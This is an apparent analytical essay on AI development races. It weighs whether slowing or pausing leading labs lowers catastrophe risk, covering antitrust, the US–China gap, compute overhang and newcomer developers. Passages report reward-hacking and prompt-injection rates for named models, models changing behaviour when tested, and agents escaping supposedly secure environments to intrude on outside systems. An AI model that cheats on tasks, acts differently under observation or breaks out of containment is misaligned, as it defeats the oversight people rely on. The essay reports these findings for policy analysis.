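Competitors that agree to slow down face an obstacle in antitrust law, which exists to stop rivals from limiting what they offer. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that Gan cites, thinks that even the accord, whose signatories promise to meet regularly to set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns. American courts judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks this leaves room to treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. He does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. His model does not include prices, so it can't be used to estimate what customers would lose.

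Fudenberg and Koh name the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among the critics of pacing who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Allyn reported the same worry about companies that are trying to catch up. Companies' support for a common rule that would bind them does not refute this concern. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita saying that firms may back regulation because shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. But a company could want such a rule for both safety and profit, and its public statements would look the same.

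On safety alone, fewer competitors may be better. In Gan's model, two racing laboratories take about 28 months and carry a 53 percent risk, three take 18 months with a 75 percent risk, and four take under 15 months with an 81 percent risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. Neither result addresses critics' objections to the prices a few protected companies could charge and the power they would have, or gives reason to expect that companies outside the agreement will accept it.

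Followers have a particular reason to refuse a rule that slows everyone equally, because the company in front would keep the best chance of winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader stops first and the follower may race until it catches up. That would answer much of the complaint that slowing down entrenches the leader, but a careful leader would have to let a possibly careless rival catch up and trust it to slow down afterwards.

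## Whether it matters which developer arrives first

Slowing a careful leader can let a rival arrive first, but this does harm only if the rival's carelessness adds more risk than the extra time removes. In the example with laboratories A and B, delaying A by 12 months means B arrives first, six months later than A would have. Those six months remove about 11 percent of the risk, so the delay does harm only if B's starting risk is above about 0.34, compared with A's 0.30.

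In general, letting the follower go first does harm only if its risk is more than 1/(1 − *m*)^*k* times the leader's, where *m* is the share of the risk that a month of waiting removes and *k* is how many months the follower trails. The next table shows this threshold as a percentage above the leader's risk.

| Follower trails by | A month removes 0.5% | A month removes 2% | A month removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
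| 7 weeks | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 6 months | 3% | 13% | 36% |
| 12 months | 6% | 27% | 85% |

The top row roughly fits the leading American companies, and the middle row fits China's lag behind them. When a rival is only weeks behind, a change of leader gains the world almost no extra time, so even a slight difference in how careful the two developers are determines whether the change helps or hurts.

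A's risk of 0.30 assumes that A spends its six-month lead on safety. If A wasted the lead, its risk would be 0.39, and its slip would do harm only if B's risk were above 0.44. Losing a leader therefore does less harm if that leader never meant to slow down.

In the reverse case, the careless laboratory is on course to reach AGI in month 24 and the careful one in month 30. A 12-month delay at the careless laboratory then cuts the risk from 0.50 to 0.27. About a quarter of this reduction comes from AGI arriving six months later. The rest comes in nearly equal parts from the change of builder and from the careful laboratory's new lead, which it can use for safety work.

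Slowing a careless leader lowers the risk more than slowing a careful one raises it, because the extra time helps in both cases. The slip raises the risk by 0.14 if the leader is careful and lowers it by 0.23 if the leader is careless. Someone who has no idea which laboratory is in front should expect the slip to lower the risk, from 0.40 to 0.35 on average. Only someone who is more than about 62 percent sure that the leader is the careful one should expect the slip to raise the risk.

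### The case for a careful laboratory at the front

People who want a careful laboratory to lead usually think that alignment is a matter of degree. In their view, testing, monitoring and good security could make the first roughly human-level systems safe enough to use, even without a scientific breakthrough, if the developer pays for these measures. It then matters who arrives first, because some developers will pay for more of them than others.

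*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing, but one of its points supports this view. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so developers who ignore safety may well arrive first. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

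Anthropic adds that the size of the lead affects how careful everyone is. It argues that if Chinese laboratories were level or close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. By this argument, a careful laboratory needs to be comfortably ahead.

Critics reply that a careful laboratory in the lead speeds up the race it wants to make safe, because each of its products gives competitors a reason to launch sooner and each launch draws more money, chips and talent into the field. Defenders of the strategy think that one company's contribution is small when many are competing. They also point out that launching a product earlier does not bring AGI forward by the same amount. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 less than four months later, and its researchers would have kept working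 regardless of the launch date. Early launches may also alert lawmakers sooner.

In the example, A's presence would do net harm only if it sped B up by more than 19 months, because without A, B would need until about month 49 to bring the risk down to 0.30. If B's starting risk were 0.40 instead of 0.50, a speed-up of just over eight months would be enough. If B were as careful as A, A's presence would raise the risk even if it did not speed B up at all, because A would bring AGI forward by six months. The criticism is therefore strongest when the laboratories are about equally careful.

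The same critics expect a careful laboratory to weaken support for regulation, because it has to attract investors and talented staff, which is hard while saying that development should stop until someone shows it is safe. The record is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies, reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on AI policy and found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety rules. OpenAI, for instance, opposed California's safety bill SB 53. But when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, both made it conditional on companies in several countries stopping at the same time.

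One reviewer also thought that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If a careful company can improve other companies' safety practices by example, as Amodei's race to the top assumes, it can also weaken those practices by retreating from its own commitments.

### If no laboratory can align these systems

Some people who fear extinction think it matters little which laboratory reaches AGI first, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and the leading companies' models are all about equally far from that goal. They therefore think that slowing any leading laboratory helps. If two of the top three collapsed, AGI would probably take longer, and the third would feel less pressure to hurry. Companies further back might also slow down, because they would have fewer leaders to copy. On this view, talented people who leave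 a top laboratory do good even if their departure leaves it worse run.

With a six-month gap, a follower does harm by going first only if it is at least 13 percent more dangerous than the leader. If the leader's risk is above about 0.89, no follower can be that much more dangerous, because a risk cannot exceed 1, and slowing the leader then always helps.

This still depends on waiting being useful. If a month of waiting removes only 0.5 percent of the risk, the limit rises from 0.89 to 0.97. If alignment is hopeless and nothing else changes, a delay postpones the catastrophe without making it less likely. The pessimist therefore needs some other use for the time, such as persuading governments to forbid superintelligence or finding a different way to build it. The pessimist also has to be right about every laboratory. Someone who gives a careful company a 50 percent chance of failure and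 a careless one 70 percent is pessimistic about both, but should still worry about letting the careless one get there first.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The grades run from A+ to F, and the overall score is out of 4.3.

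| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | F | D− | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D− | D | F |
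| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The top three American companies score well above the three Chinese ones, but two of the Chinese companies outscore Elon Musk's xAI. None of the Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each capability requires. The Future of Life Institute says their framework grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

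These grades depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and a company that does careful work in private would score badly. The institute also warns that American and Chinese companies are hard to compare fairly, because American companies often make voluntary promises, while Chinese companies may respond more to laws and government standards, including drafts that are not yet in force. The institute can't assess how well companies protect their trained models from theft, because companies rarely disclose those protections.

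Existential safety is the category most relevant to survival, and no company scored well in it. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored higher mainly because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. That research may help, but it often helps every developer that reads it, so it is weaker evidence of how safe a company's own AGI would be.

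The index also gives a reason to doubt the example's assumption that a company's care is fixed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and some now make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable. The difference between a careful laboratory and a careless one could therefore shrink in a tight race, just when it matters who wins.

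### What tests of the models add

Tests of finished models avoid some of the problems with disclosure. Gray Swan, a security company, runs its own private tests on new models and reports the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as 4.1 percent each, and for xAI's Grok 4.7 as 50.9 percent. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

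These gaps are large, but models from the same company can also differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking also changes with the test. Google had the best results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for an Nvidia model.

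A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks suggests that a company has worked hard on its model's behavior. It is weaker evidence of how an AGI would behave, because a more capable system may behave well only while someone is checking. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behavior in response.

### The intrusions of 2026

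The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened outside the conditions the companies had planned for, so they are harder to dismiss as a product of the test. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the agents started from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. These two companies have the highest grades in the index, whose evidence cutoff came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

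The lack of similar reports from xAI or the Chinese laboratories is little evidence that they are more careful than OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic found its intrusions only by reviewing past test runs, and a company that never does such a review has nothing to report. A company with weaker models may have agents that would fail to break out if they tried.

The intrusions are better evidence of the level of risk at the best-graded companies than of the differences between companies. If they show that A's starting risk is 0.45 instead of 0.30, while B's remains 0.50, then A's 12-month slip no longer does harm, because the risk falls slightly to 0.44. If they show that containing such agents is harder than expected, both figures should rise in proportion, and the slip would be as harmful as before, relative to the starting risk. Both companies believed their test environments were secure, which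 suggests that other developers are likely to have the same problem.

The evidence isn't enough to determine which of the top three American companies should arrive first. Anthropic has the best grades, OpenAI has the lowest rate of reward hacking, and Google has the best protection against prompt injection. They are so close in time that a difference of about 3 percent in risk would determine which should arrive first, and no existing grade or test can detect a difference that small. For an outsider, slowing whichever company is in front is close to the coin toss described earlier, with a small expected gain from the extra time.

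The evidence against xAI is more consistent. The company has a failing grade, the reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team, and its model cheated in half of the test runs. A slowdown that put xAI in first place could plausibly do harm.

### Survival and who holds power afterwards

A laboratory or country can also want to arrive first to gain power. Humanity could survive and still have a terrible future. If a dictator used obedient AI to rule the world forever, that would count as survival, because a human would still be in control. Someone can therefore believe that two developers are equally likely to cause extinction and still care very much which of them wins.

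The aims of winning the race and avoiding extinction can conflict. Suppose a government gives extinction a value of 0, survival after its own victory a value of 1, and survival after its rival's victory a value of 0.5. If it rushes, it wins with a 40 percent risk of extinction, for an expected value of 0.6. If it holds back, the rival wins with a 20 percent risk, for an expected value of 0.4. The government therefore prefers to rush, although this doubles the risk of extinction. It would hold back only if it valued survival after the rival's victory at more than 0.75.

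Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about this kind of reasoning. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. In an AI race, officials might similarly accept a greater than ten percent risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

Which company builds AGI first may matter less for who holds power than for whether humanity survives, because a government can overrule the company. In June 2026, the American Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. The Future of Life Institute reports that when interviewers asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a deadly strike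 on a school in Iran, he said he did not know how the military had used the model. A company's values affect how it trains and tests a model, but they may have little influence on what a state does with it.

### The argument about China

In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. China doesn't match 2028's American models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules for the technology. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster, sells cheap AI to much of the world, and has a military hacking force that democracies can no longer outmatch.

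The difference between these two futures is mostly about power. The paper warns that AI could let the Chinese Communist Party automate repression that now requires many human enforcers, and could shift the military balance. President Trump makes a similar objection to slowing down. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and will continue to do so. This may be a good argument about power, but only if people can control what they build, because otherwise the country that builds it first wins nothing.

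Anthropic also makes an argument about survival, based on the safety practices of Chinese laboratories. In 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common method of getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies also often release models with open weights, which lets anyone remove the models' safeguards.

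Anthropic is an interested party, but the July index supports the same conclusion. However, the figures mostly concern misuse by people. A model can refuse to help a terrorist and still pursue goals of its own, and the danger of a model that obeys every malicious request may be its obedience. The evidence supports the claim that Chinese companies currently take less care, but it does little to show how much more likely their AGI would be to escape human control.

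The case against racing holds even if Chinese laboratories are careless. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers that a race would create or increase. The United States might lose. The race might lead to war, because each side would fear the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan. And both sides would have less time and money for alignment, share less safety research, and have reasons to loosen their restraints.

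They also answer Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that a healthy lead would give the United States room to be careful at the end. His plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then pressure or disarm China with acceptable losses. It also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

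Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States, many of them in the technology industry. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But if China comes to believe that the United States is racing, it may feel compelled to race too.

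China is about six months behind. If a month of waiting removes 2 percent of the risk, a Chinese developer would have to be about 13 percent more dangerous than an American one for a change of leader to do harm. That difference is plausible, given how little most Chinese companies have published about their safety work. So an American halt long enough to let China pass would probably lower the chance of survival, if the American companies would otherwise have spent their lead on safety. If they would have wasted it, the required difference rises to about 47 percent in the example with laboratories A and B, and the evidence doesn't support a difference that large with any confidence.

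None of this makes racing safer. A slowdown that uses up only part of the lead leaves the same country in front. Racing can also eliminate the American builder's advantage in care, which was the reason to race. If racing raised the American builder's risk from 0.30 to 0.45, winning would be no safer than letting a Chinese builder with a risk of 0.50 arrive six months later.

The United States could also make the outcome depend less on who is first by helping its rival to be safer. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, because it would give whoever arrives first a better chance of knowing how to align the system. If such research cut B's starting risk from 0.50 to 0.40, A's 12-month slip would leave the risk at 0.35 instead of 0.44. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best when the United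 States has a large lead. Rendall and colleagues expect that pursuing such a lead would make cooperation on safety harder.

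## How a delay for everyone changes the set of competitors

Under the rule for small changes, slowing every developer by a month leaves the leader's lead unchanged, but only if the set of developers stays the same. During a long delay, chips get cheaper and methods spread, so more companies and countries may become able to build AGI. Some of these new competitors may stay outside whatever agreement caused the delay.

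### The 2023 case for early AGI

In early 2023 some people who feared an AI catastrophe argued that early AGI might be safer than late AGI. The leading companies were few, Western, and seemed to take safety seriously. With fewer contenders, the leaders would feel less pressure to rush. If the boom in language models had come ten years later, China might have been a stronger competitor. Regulation would then have depended more on agreement between governments, which is much harder to reach than rules within one country.

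Others replied that the point about China mattered a lot if AGI was 30 years away but much less if it was ten. One commenter estimated that America led China by several years, far longer than the American companies led each other. He or she therefore worried more about races between companies. Chinese models are now only months behind, so either the estimate was too generous or the lead shrank quickly. Either way, hurrying can no longer keep China out of the race, though it might have seemed possible in 2023.

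Even the people who made the case did not want to speed AI up at that point. They thought safety research needed years because each result builds on earlier ones, and the field was growing by about 28 percent a year. They would have slowed AI down in 2023 if they could have, but they were unsure about stopping it for five years.

### Developers that come within reach

As McAleese (2022) describes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cheaper hardware adds competitors. At first, only a company or country with a very large budget can afford to build a superintelligence, but as chips get cheaper, smaller organizations can afford it too. McAleese expects this to make the race more dangerous, because small laboratories may have no safety team, a large group of competitors finds it harder to agree than a small one, and inspectors can watch large companies more easily than small ones.

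A rough calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose the leader has just enough computing power to build AGI, and everyone then waits. Every eight months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed, according to the estimate Carlsmith uses. The table shows the smallest share of the leader's computing power that a developer could have at the start and still be able to build AGI after the wait.

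| Length of the wait | If its computing power stays the same | If its computing power doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 35% | 18% |
| 24 months | 13% | 3% |
| 36 months | 4% | 0.6% |

The table relies on Carlsmith's figures, which are uncertain. It also assumes that every developer learns of each improvement, so newcomers would probably take longer than the table shows.

A cap on the size of training runs also helps newcomers because it stops the leaders first, a drawback that *Cruxes for overhang* accepts. While the cap lasts, new companies could learn what the leaders already know.

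### The overhang argument

The leading developers may also move faster after a delay than before it. While training runs are capped, chips and training methods keep improving. When the cap ends, a laboratory can use all these improvements at once in a much larger training run. Its models may then advance in months through levels of ability that would otherwise have taken years, including the most dangerous levels just before AGI. The unused capacity that allows this jump is called an overhang.

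A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power. That looks too high. The commenter's evidence was a graphics chip that ran AI models four times as fast as its predecessor, but Nvidia released those two chips about two years apart, a pace that would give a factor of eight over three years. The commenter also expected better algorithms to add to the increase.

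To illustrate how a jump would change the time available, suppose AGI is 24 months away and a pause stops all progress for 12 months. The final stretch, the second half of the remaining progress, would normally take a year.

| Speed after the pause (normal = 1) | AGI arrives in month | Final stretch (months) | Months before the final stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
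| 1.25 | 31.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 | 18 |

If development after the pause runs at one and a half times the normal speed, the pause adds eight early months and removes four late ones, so it helps only if a late month is worth less than two early ones. At double speed, AGI arrives on its original date, and the pause replaces six late months with six early ones.

*Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* gives a reason to think the months just before AGI are worth much more than earlier ones. Before 2020, alignment researchers did not expect the most powerful AI systems to be language models, which casts doubt on how useful their early work was. If AGI again takes an unexpected form, most of the good research will come in the last few years, when researchers know what kind of system they are dealing with. By that reasoning, even a modest overhang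 could make a pause harmful.

### When the overhang argument fails

An overhang causes a jump only if the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and progress then returns most of the way to its old trend. If the limit stays in force, unused chips do no harm. *Cruxes for overhang* therefore suggests a limit that rises gradually, or safety audits of training runs, instead of a limit that disappears on a fixed date.

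Progress may not return to its old trend after a pause, because laboratories learn from each training run. A company that wants to train a model ten times larger than any before will do better if it has already trained a smaller one. Better AI also helps build the next generation, and a paused company misses some of that help.

Slowdowns that make computing power more expensive or reduce the spread of ideas do not leave an overhang of unused capacity. McAleese suggests slowing progress in hardware. This would delay the richest laboratory in building superintelligence, and the number of laboratories that can afford to build it would not grow in the meantime. Limiting chips would therefore address both the overhang and the newcomers, although McAleese expects manufacturers to resist it.

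Scarce chips could also push laboratories to find more efficient methods. One commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* argued that companies neglect large gains in efficiency because they can buy more chips instead, and that some of the neglected methods might also work at a larger scale. The article's author doubted that companies were neglecting such gains. China's experience offers some evidence for each side. DeepSeek trained strong models with a fraction of its American rivals' computing power. But Anthropic argues that such innovations have not made up for China's shortage of chips, since finding better algorithms also takes computing power.

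There are few good historical parallels. A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* points to the naval treaties between the world wars. Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan withdrew when the limits began to constrain it. The treaties show that countries may evade limits or withdraw suddenly, but they are weaker evidence of an overhang, because navies would have grown quickly before and during a world war even without earlier limits.

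*Against “argument from overhang risk”* advises presuming that a delay matters more than any overhang it creates. That is reasonable for the arrival date, since progress would have to make up all the lost time to cancel the delay. It is less convincing for the final stretch, which gets shorter whenever progress speeds up at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, reject the overhang argument altogether. On their book's website, *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* calls racing ahead suicidal because nobody is close to solving alignment.

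The overhang argument and the claim that a leader who pauses alone loses its lead are each strongest when the other is weakest, though people who oppose pauses sometimes combine them. If progress jumps back to its old trend after a pause, the leader also recovers most of its lead. If progress only resumes at its old speed, there is no jump, and the leader permanently loses the time it spent paused.

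### Chinese chips up to 2030

China has the most to gain of any rival from a delay, if its chip industry improves in the meantime. In the best-documented forecasts, that industry falls further behind at first. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic uses the same figures for 2026 and 2027 to argue that the gap is widening.

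The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. It expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, has begun making a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but that only a fifth of what it makes is usable.

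Other forecasters are more optimistic about China. In *Escape Velocity*, Futurum puts Chinese memory one generation behind and expects changes in the memory market to give China a chance to catch up in 2028. Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* reports the research firm Bernstein's forecast that China's supply of AI chips could pass domestic demand by 2028. This does not contradict Epoch's forecast, because China could meet its own demand for chips and still produce far less than Nvidia.

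Chinese developers also use a lot of computing power that Huawei does not supply. Remote access to foreign data centers provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips provide another fifth, according to figures Hindustan Times cites from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that remote access would grow from the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

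New American controls threaten that growth. Tencent has warned that it will train its models more slowly, and smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more exposed because they have no other business to fund them through delays. Stockpiled chips and capacity rented in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan may reduce the effect, and a change in American policy could reverse it. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

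These forecasts suggest that the gap in computing power will widen until about 2028 if the controls hold. The years from 2028 to 2030 are less certain. *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an anonymous website, relays a Reuters report that China has built a prototype of the machines that print the finest circuits. The first working chips are expected between 2028 and 2030, and large-scale production would take longer. China also has plenty of electricity for more chips. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, thinks energy will decide the contest, but he also estimates that Huawei's recent chips can use at most a tenth of China's data-center capacity by the end of 2026, so for now chips limit China more than power does.

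A delay for everyone from 2028 to 2030 would therefore probably not give China a larger share of the world's computing power, while a delay into the late 2030s might. But China's computing power can grow even if its share shrinks. If Nvidia's output triples while Huawei's output halves relative to Nvidia's, Huawei still produces 50 percent more than before. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power AGI requires, so China could fall further behind and still come within reach of AGI. The forecasts assume that American companies keep buying chips, which a slowdown for everyone might prevent.

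### What later arrival adds

Like Carlsmith, McAleese compares the gain from waiting for superintelligence with the other dangers that persist in the meantime. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Dangers that build up steadily, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, add about 0.003 points a year, so the gain from waiting is around 300 times as large as the added risk.

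New technologies such as engineered viruses are a stronger reason to hurry, since an aligned superintelligence might protect people from them. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts the risk from these technologies at about 8 percent over the century. Spread evenly, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, so waiting still helps at first. It would stop helping once alignment research became much less productive or the other technologies became more dangerous.

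McAleese's gain of one point a year is small compared with the roughly 6.5 points that the first year of waiting removes in the example of laboratories A and B. If waiting helps so little, a single dangerous newcomer could cancel the gain from many years of it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. The ranges below cover the estimates of its two authors, who call them rough. Every row except the first assumes that AI does not take over.

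| AI does all AI research by the end of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States reaches AGI before China (one author) | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76–80% | 80–87% | 75–80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97–98.5% | 96–97% | 95–95.5% |

Forethought thinks an AI takeover is less likely at the later dates. More people will have worked on preventing it, and the takeoff period will probably be longer, which gives humans more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones. However, today's models absorb a good deal about human values from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not, which could make a takeover more likely.

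Both authors rate the future as best if the change comes in 2035, partly because they expect China to have more power by 2045, which is a judgment more about who holds power than about survival. For survival, the main drawback of waiting shown in the table is a greater chance of another kind of catastrophe, which rises by two or three percentage points between 2027 and 2045. Many such catastrophes would leave survivors, so the drop in takeover risk needed to offset this rise is at most about three points.

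The note compares worlds in which AI arrives at different dates, but it does not predict what a deliberate delay would do. One reason it gives for a longer takeoff period in 2045 is that AI would have turned out to be harder to improve. A treaty would not make AI harder to improve, and if chips pile up while it is in force, the takeoff period could be shorter instead, and some of the note's argument for later dates would not apply.

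In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) favors a shorter delay because he counts the people who would die of age and disease while waiting. His simplest model finds the launch date that maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today, assuming that a safe superintelligence would let them live about 1,400 more years. If the risk starts at 30 percent and falls by 2 percent of its value each month, as in the example with laboratories A and B, the best wait is about five years. With McAleese's figures, it is best to launch at once. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer in both cases.

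In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up sharply once researchers have an AGI to study. Safety progress is then very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. He therefore favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years.

Bostrom notes that a leader can pause alone only until others catch up, so a long early delay that lets in new competitors could deprive the leader of its most productive months of safety work. He also warns that an early pause may drive research to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, and that people who come to see it as pointless may refuse a later one. If the United States and China were equally advanced near the end of development, he thinks they might still agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors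 verify the suspension.

### When newcomers outweigh the extra time

A delay can go on too long, as adding a third laboratory to the earlier example shows. Laboratory C is as careless as B and will build AGI in month 42. It stays outside the agreement, so its date does not change when A and B slow down together.

| A and B slip by | AGI arrives in month | First builder | Its lead (months) | Risk |
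|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 24 | A | 6 | 0.30 |
| 6 months | 30 | A | 6 | 0.27 |
| 12 months | 36 | A | 6 | 0.24 |
| 15 months | 39 | A | 3 | 0.27 |
| 24 months | 42 | C | 6 | 0.35 |

The best delay is 12 months. After that, A's shrinking lead over C raises the risk more than the extra time lowers it, and once C is first, the risk is higher than with no delay. If the agreement also bound C, a 24-month delay would lower the risk to 0.18. If C stayed outside but was as careful as A, the risk after the same delay would be 0.21, so an outsider is a reason for a short delay only if it is likely to be careless.

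Newcomers that join the agreement still add to the number of competitors. In Gan's model, this raises the risk from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. If each month of waiting removes 2 percent of the remaining risk, it takes about 17 months to offset the increase from the third laboratory and less than four months to offset the increase from the fourth. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, offsetting the same increases would take 22 years and six years.

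The argument that a delay lets in new competitors was stronger when only two or three developers had a chance of building AGI. Several American companies are now close together and China is months behind, so one more competitor would add less pressure than it would have a decade ago. A common delay of a year or so is unlikely to bring in enough newcomers to outweigh the extra safety work, if that work is nearly as productive as in the example. If safety work is as slow as McAleese estimates, even one careless newcomer could outweigh it. A delay of many years is harder to defend unless it also limits chips or covers new developers before they are close to building AGI.

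## Which slowdowns lower risk in a simulated two-country race

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan combines his catch-up law with a formula for catastrophe risk to simulate two rival countries during the takeoff period. The follower is about as far behind as China is behind the United States. The simulation counts the danger from both countries' AI, so a slowdown that makes the leader safer can still raise the risk for the world.

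### How danger builds up

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI automates AI programming, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. A country's hazard at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*).

- *h* is the danger per month of having AI of a given capability in use, even if nobody improves it.
- *k* is the danger of each step up in capability, which arises because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. The faster a country advances, the more of this danger it takes on each month.
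- *S* is the country's stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers at every later level of capability.

A year of ordinary safety research adds about 1.03 to *S* and cuts the later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. Each month of research therefore cuts the later hazard by about 8 percent, four times the rate in the example with laboratories A and B, so waiting helps much more here.

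A country that stops advancing removes the second danger but not the first. The formula gives the following chances of catastrophe for a leader that races ahead and then stops, before any further safety research.

| Where the leader stops | Month it gets there | Chance of catastrophe in the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the scale | 0 | 0.2% |
| Halfway | 15 | 5% |
| Top of the scale | 18 | 45% |

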